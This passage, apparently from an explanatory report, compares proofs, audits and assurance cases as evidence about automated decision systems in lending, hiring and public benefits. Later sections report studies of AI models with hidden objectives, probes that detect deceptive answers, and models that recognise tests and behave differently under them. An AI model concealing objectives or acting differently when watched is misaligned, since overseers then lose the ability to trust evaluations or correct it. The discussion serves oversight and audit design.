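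The committees drafting the remaining European standards could decide whether proofs count as evidence of robustness, and for which disturbances. These choices affect people who will never see the committees' papers. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness about the drafting work.

### Banks in the United States

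In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It ties the rigour of testing and oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much of the bank's business relies on it.

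The guidance divides validation into three parts. The bank assesses whether the model's design is sound, compares its outputs with what happened, and monitors its performance as conditions change. The bank should also subject models to "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. A proof would fit best in the assessment of the design. For example, a challenger could ask for a proof that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. A proof cannot replace comparing predicted defaults with real ones.

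The guidance defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so materiality here means importance to the bank. A model for $300 loans could wrongly refuse thousands of people and still count as immaterial because the loans add up to so little. Applicants have to rely on other laws, such as those against lending discrimination.

The guidance is also narrow in scope. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, so like the AI Act it leaves out programs such as the toy income test. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew separate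 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced a coming request for information about banks' use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported that by June regulators were questioning banks about their use of AI but were not yet being prescriptive.

### Federal departments in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last revised in June 2025, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment, which measures harm to the people affected, and publish the results before putting a system into production. Departments must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. The directive also covers rule-based software.

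The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places an automated decision system at one of four levels, from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. At the upper two levels, a person has to make the final decision.

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation gets a 15% reduction in its risk score, which can lower the system's level. Level 3 starts just above 50%, so a system with a risk score of 55% would fall to level 2 and could decide cases without a person. The reduction makes sense if the safeguards work, but if they exist only in the answers, the department has removed the person from the decision without adding the protection it promised.

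Peer review is the main protection against this, and a proof would enter the file at that stage. From level 2 upwards, experts examine the assessment and its supporting documents, including their technical soundness (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. If a department had proved that its program never refuses an eligible applicant, the reviewers could compare the specification with the statute, and the public could read their conclusions.

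### Compliance evidence that software can read

Most of this evidence consists of documents that people write by hand, often long after the model was trained. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes producing it automatically during training. The paper extends OSCAL, a format the US government uses for security evidence about cloud services, with 16 properties for AI. A compliance officer writes each check as a measure, a threshold and a reason for the threshold, and links it to a risk the organisation has identified. Software runs the checks and records the results, hashes of the data and model, and a list of the software libraries. A failed check can stop the training, issue a warning or just be logged.

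They tried this on a simple credit model trained on a public German dataset of 1,000 people:

| Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of good and bad credit risks in the data | 0.429 | above 0.20 | pass |
| Ratio between the sexes in the data | 0.818 | above 0.80 | pass |
| Ratio between age groups in the data | 0.286 | above 0.50 | fail |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | pass |
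| Gap between the sexes in the model's decisions | 0.012 | below 0.10 | pass |

The researchers had corrected only for sex, so the age disparity remained after training, and the software opened a task to deal with it. In a second trial, they measured the accuracy of a published model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. They did this separately by patients' age and sex, which gave 37 results. The recorded hash of the model's weights would help an investigator identify which version a hospital used. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software, but the code is open, so others can repeat the trials.

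### Files that are complete and wrong

A file can contain every required item and still describe the system inaccurately. In the credit trial, the results table gives a ratio of 0.818 between the sexes, which passes. But the accompanying text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail.

The ratio of 0.787 also seems to be calculated from the unfavourable label instead of the favourable one. The dataset labels 109 of its 310 women and 191 of its 690 men as bad credit risks, which gives exactly the two percentages in the text. But the check is based on the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline that compares how often groups get the favourable outcome. In the dataset, 64.8% of the women and 72.3% of the men have the favourable label, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. All three ratios would be valid entries in the file, because the format's automatic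 validation checks only the file's structure.

Legal labels can be wrong in the same way, and a program that reads the file cannot detect the error. For example, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues place the CT system under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers public benefits and services, but medical devices come under Annex I.

These errors are still easier to find in a structured file than in a slide deck. The file includes the name of the measure and a hash of the data, so an authority that obtains the data can recalculate the ratio in seconds. For a formal finding, the entry could include the property, the model's hash and a reference to a proof certificate. The authority could then run the checker without access to any applicant's data, though someone would still have to read the specification. This would be a new use of the method. Kekatos and colleagues surveyed 121 works related to fact-checking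 and found that the literature on regulatory duties consisted almost entirely of regulation and background, with hardly any formal methods.

For the most critical aviation software (level A), someone other than the author has to verify that 30 of the 71 objectives are met. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for a credit model that its provider assesses alone, so an authority that receives the provider's file on such a model should recalculate at least a few of the figures before relying on the rest.

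## Combining proofs with audits

An authority that recalculates a few figures from a provider's file is carrying out a small audit. An audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, usually by sampling decisions and reviewing records. It can cover matters that no formal proof can, such as whether caseworkers read the files they sign. How much it can establish depends on what the auditor is allowed to see.

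### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. For a lender's credit model, they would work out roughly like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (outputs only) | Submit applications and record the decisions | That a fault exists, with an example |
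| Grey-box (some internal values) | Also see probabilities or some intermediate results | How close a decision was to going the other way |
| White-box (the whole model) | Read the weights, calculate gradients, retrain the model, run a verifier | Faults that an outsider would be unlikely to guess and, for small models, a proof that there are none |
| Outside-the-box (code and records) | Read the source code, training data, design documents and internal test results | Where a fault came from and what the developer knew |

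Casper and colleagues argue that access to outputs alone is too weak for a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the rest without further assumptions. The auditor also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a filter catches some of the model's mistakes, the auditor can't tell what would happen if the lender removed it.

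A gradient gives the rate at which a model's score changes with each input, so an auditor can use it to find the small change most likely to reverse a decision. Software can calculate the gradient in one pass if the auditor has the model's weights, but an auditor who sees only the scores of a model with 500 inputs needs about 500 extra queries to estimate it for a single applicant.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest remote interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without letting anyone copy the weights, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

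*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least output access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and works whatever is inside it. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since output access can be necessary but insufficient. But the paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is false if the system can recognise a test.

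Later experiments support deeper access. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a contest in which teams searched an AI model for a hidden objective. Teams with tools for analysing the model's internal calculations clearly outperformed a team without access to the data. In another study the paper cites, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. Even a 1% error rate matters when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, such a classifier flags at most 99 of them along with about 999 honest ones, so a flag justifies investigating a response but doesn't establish that it is deceptive.

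### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

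The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

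For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Yet the researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and outsiders can't check that decision. Employers also have a reason to avoid being covered, since the fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published audit with bad results could expose an employer to a much more expensive discrimination claim.

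The published audits also have problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, so the figures on its website may include few or none of its own applicants. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

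The ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 25 people whose sex nobody recorded. If they were all women, the selection rate for women would be 40/125 if the tool rejected them all and 65/125 if it advanced them all, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the necessary numbers, and found that in the worst case 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the applicants with unrecorded race or sex belonged to each group in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share would fall to 28%.

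The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department's first two years of enforcement had been ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

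The department had already told the city council that it lacked expertise. In June 2025 its commissioner, Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, explained that it was not a specialist in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that it accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

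Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Under Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, employers will have to notify people about automated tools but need not audit them, though courts may consider evidence of testing for bias (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

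### Audit-washing

A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades people that somebody has checked the system. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that falsely assure people that an organisation complies with laws or norms. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although several courts ruled against Google's services during the same period. Such assessments are easy to pass because they measure a company against its own goals.

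An audit can also be independent and critical without changing much. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit that produced a damning 89-page report in 2020. The company did not have to follow the recommendations, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change the auditors called for.

Gerchick and colleagues found signs of audit-washing in New York. One software vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Some auditors used artificial test data, and at least one audit took its scores from a random number generator. Random scores treat all groups alike on average, so such an audit would make any tool look fair.

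Proofs are open to similar abuse. A lender could advertise its model as "mathematically proven" to be fair after proving only that the model ignores the applicant's recorded sex. A partial safeguard for both audits and proofs is to have someone other than the controller choose what the auditor or verifier checks, before anyone has seen the results.

### Software that recognises a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars used software to inject a urea solution into the exhaust and reduce nitrogen oxides. The cars passed official emissions tests, but *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) explains that the software worked as expected only in or very close to laboratory conditions. The test results were therefore real measurements that showed little about emissions on the road. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) argues that the regulations made this cheating easy, because there was only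 one precisely defined test and a programmer could write code to recognise it.

*Is your software on dope?* (2017) calls software "doped" if the manufacturer has made it work against the interests of the device's owner or the public, as when a printer refuses other companies' ink cartridges. Under a simple formal definition, a program is clean if it gives the same output for any two equivalent inputs within an agreed standard range, such as two compatible cartridges. This definition catches the printer, but Volkswagen's software would pass because the standard range contained only the official test and the software cheated outside it.

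*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) therefore uses a stronger definition called robust cleanness, under which small changes from the test conditions may cause only small changes in the output. Let *i* be a standard input, such as the speeds driven in the official test, and *i*′ any other input. Write P(*i*) for the program's output and *d* for the distance between two inputs or two outputs. In simplified form, the program is robustly clean if

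*d*(*i*, *i*′) ≤ κ₁ implies *d*(P(*i*), P(*i*′)) ≤ κ₂.

For a car, the comparison continues as long as the drive stays close to the official test. Suppose, for illustration, that κ₁ is 10 km/h and κ₂ is 40 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. A car emits 70 milligrams per kilometre in the test and 600 on a drive that is always 5 km/h faster. The speed differs by less than κ₁, but the emissions differ by 530 milligrams per kilometre, far more than κ₂, so the software is not robustly clean.

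The manufacturer and the user, or a regulator acting for the user, have to agree on the two limits. If κ₁ is 10 km/h, a manufacturer could still turn off the exhaust treatment at a difference of 11 km/h. If κ₂ is too small, a legitimate engine that emits somewhat more at higher speeds will fail.

A road test can find a violation of this definition, but only a proof can cover every drive near the official one. A verifier also analyses the code without running it, so the program has no test to detect. The controller must still hand over the program it actually uses.

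If an auditor can't get the code, sampling real decisions from the log is safer than submitting test applications. The log shows what happened to real customers, while a program could recognize test applications and handle them differently. Recent AI models often identify their inputs as possible tests, and Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use.

### Equal treatment and unequal results

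A proof and an audit can both be correct and still appear to contradict each other. Suppose an auditor finds that a lender approves 30% of women and 45% of men. The impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67, well below the four-fifths guideline, an employment guideline applied here to lending. The lender replies with a valid proof that changing only an applicant's recorded sex never changes a decision.

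The explanation is that another input stands in for sex. Say that the model gives a lot of weight to five years of unbroken employment, which fewer of the women have because more of them have taken time off to care for children:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved, with unbroken employment | 150 of 250 (60%) | 375 of 625 (60%) |
| Approved, without it | 150 of 750 (20%) | 75 of 375 (20%) |
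| Approved in total | 300 (30%) | 450 (45%) |

Women and men with the same employment record have the same approval rate. The overall rates differ because 62.5% of the men have unbroken employment, compared with 25% of the women.

The audit is needed to show that women do worse, and the proof to show that the model doesn't use sex directly. Together they imply that the gap comes from differences in the other inputs, provided that the model made all the decisions and no employee overruled it. The table then shows which input is responsible.

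The lender now has to justify using that input. It could use past loans to check whether unbroken employment predicts repayment, and whether another input predicts it equally well. If using a record of paying bills on time instead would lead to approval rates of 40% and 44% with no more defaults, the ratio would be 0.91 and the employment rule would be hard to defend. A court would have to decide whether the law requires the change.

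Cunningham and Witt report that, since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups in AI-assisted decisions. A solver could prove that the zip code never affects a program's result. But the program might also receive the applicant's distance from the office, which could reveal much of the same information.

The auditor also needs enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. With 20 women and 20 men, approval rates of 30% and 45% would mean six and nine approvals. Even if both groups were equally likely to be approved, a gap at least that large would occur about two times in five. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would not be a plausible explanation for the same difference in rates.

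### Matching the evidence to the claim

The lending dispute would have been shorter if both sides had said which claim they were making. Different claims about a decision system need different evidence:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The controller followed its rule | A commitment to the rule, a log, and a rerun or zero-knowledge proof of each decision | False inputs |
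| The rule is lawful | The statute, legal argument and, in the end, a court's ruling. A solver can find cases where the rule departs from one reading of the law | Duties that nobody put in the specification |
| Outcomes differ between groups | An audit of real decisions, with group membership recorded | Applicants with missing data, and people who never applied |
| A particular fact caused one decision | Counterfactual queries about the logged case | Other causes outside the program |
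| Human review is adequate | Time records, reversal rates and files with planted errors | Reviewers who take more care when they suspect a test |

Robodebt shows why the first two rows have to stay separate, because its debts followed the averaging rule and were still unlawful.

A proof helps least with the claim that a human reviewed the decision. A solver can prove that no refusal goes out without a caseworker's signature, but not that the caseworker thought about the case. If the log shows one person signing 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, each file got 72 seconds on average. An auditor could then add 50 files with known mistakes to the normal workload, holding back the letters so that nobody is harmed. If the caseworker catches only ten of the mistakes, the review is a formality. A low reversal rate alone would not establish this, because the software might nearly always be right.

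### Assurance cases

An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a railway supplier's safety case, but it can support any claim about a system. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence a reviewer can examine.

Suppose a state claims that its repaired income test wrongly refused no eligible applicant with a federal finding of disability this year. The case might depend on five steps:

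| Step | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The specification matches the law | A lawyer's signed analysis | The income limit rose in April and the specification kept the old one |
| The program meets the specification | A proof with a certificate | The proof assumes whole-dollar earnings and some files contain cents |
| The proved program made the decisions | Hashes printed on the decision letters | Staff ran an emergency version for two weeks |
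| The data match the facts | An audit of 300 random files against federal records | The database lost some of the findings |
| The letters match the program's results | The same 300 files | The mailing software used an old template |

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If the auditor finds that the database lost the federal finding in six of the 300 files, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees those applicants a correct decision, because the program treats them as having no disability and refuses any who earn between $3,261 and $6,585.

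The claim is too strong even if the auditor finds no errors. As with the 3,000 clean tests, finding no errors in 300 files only puts an upper limit on the error rate, here about 1% at 95% confidence. Among 50,000 applicants with findings, that would allow up to 500 faulty files. The proof covers every input, but the overall conclusion also depends on steps that were checked only by sampling. The state should therefore claim that the rate of wrongful refusals is low, not that there were none.

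An assurance case can also fail when every document in it is accurate, because the documents may describe different things. The proof might cover the March version of the system, while the audit covers last year's decisions and the manual describes the vendor's standard product. New York's pooled audits have this weakness, since an employer can publish correct figures about other employers' applicants. Each document should therefore state the version, the dates and the group of people it covers, so a reviewer can check whether the documents match.

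### Claims that tests cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 recent AI laws and guidelines and found what they call an audit gap. Regulators increasingly want assurance that advanced models have no hidden objectives and will not escape human control, but independent evaluators can mostly examine only outputs and documents. They argue that behavioural tests can't close this gap because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

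How strongly passing tests counts against a hidden objective depends on how well a model would conceal one. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always conceal it, passing 3,000 tests is equally likely with or without a hidden objective, so the chance stays at 5%. But if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the objective in each test, independently, it would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. Passing them all would then lower the chance of a hidden objective to about 0.3%. In practice, evaluators don't know how often such a model would reveal its objective.

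Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let independent evaluators examine a model's internal values, disable some of its components, and compare it before and after safety training. They propose this, rather than formal proofs, as the remedy. An independent body would set the pass marks in advance, and evaluators would publish failures too. The evidence would still come from samples, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that a classifier can give repeatable results without detecting what matters. If their pilot scheme fails, they think regulators should ask developers to support narrower claims.

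A sceptic could reply that most harms from automated decisions do not depend on any property that someone could prove about a model, or even find inside it. Robodebt was unlawful because of a policy choice. In New York, employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them, auditors lacked data on applicants, and complaints went to the wrong office. Access to the models' weights would not have solved any of these problems.

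Seth and Sankarapu accept part of this reply, since they consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias and robustness. But they overestimate how well such tests work in practice. Many of New York's bias audits were inconclusive because the data were incomplete, and Volkswagen passed a behavioural test for years.

For most lenders and benefits agencies, complete records and officials with the time and skill to read the audits would probably prevent more harm than a search for hidden objectives, so the sceptic has the better argument about priorities. Access to the code or model is essential when the controller has a motive to cheat and can predict the test.

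Neither tests nor proofs can currently establish that a large language model has no hidden objective. A regulator can ask for a narrower guarantee about what the model can do, such as a proof that the surrounding code blocks unsigned refusals. This guarantee holds whatever the model's objectives are.
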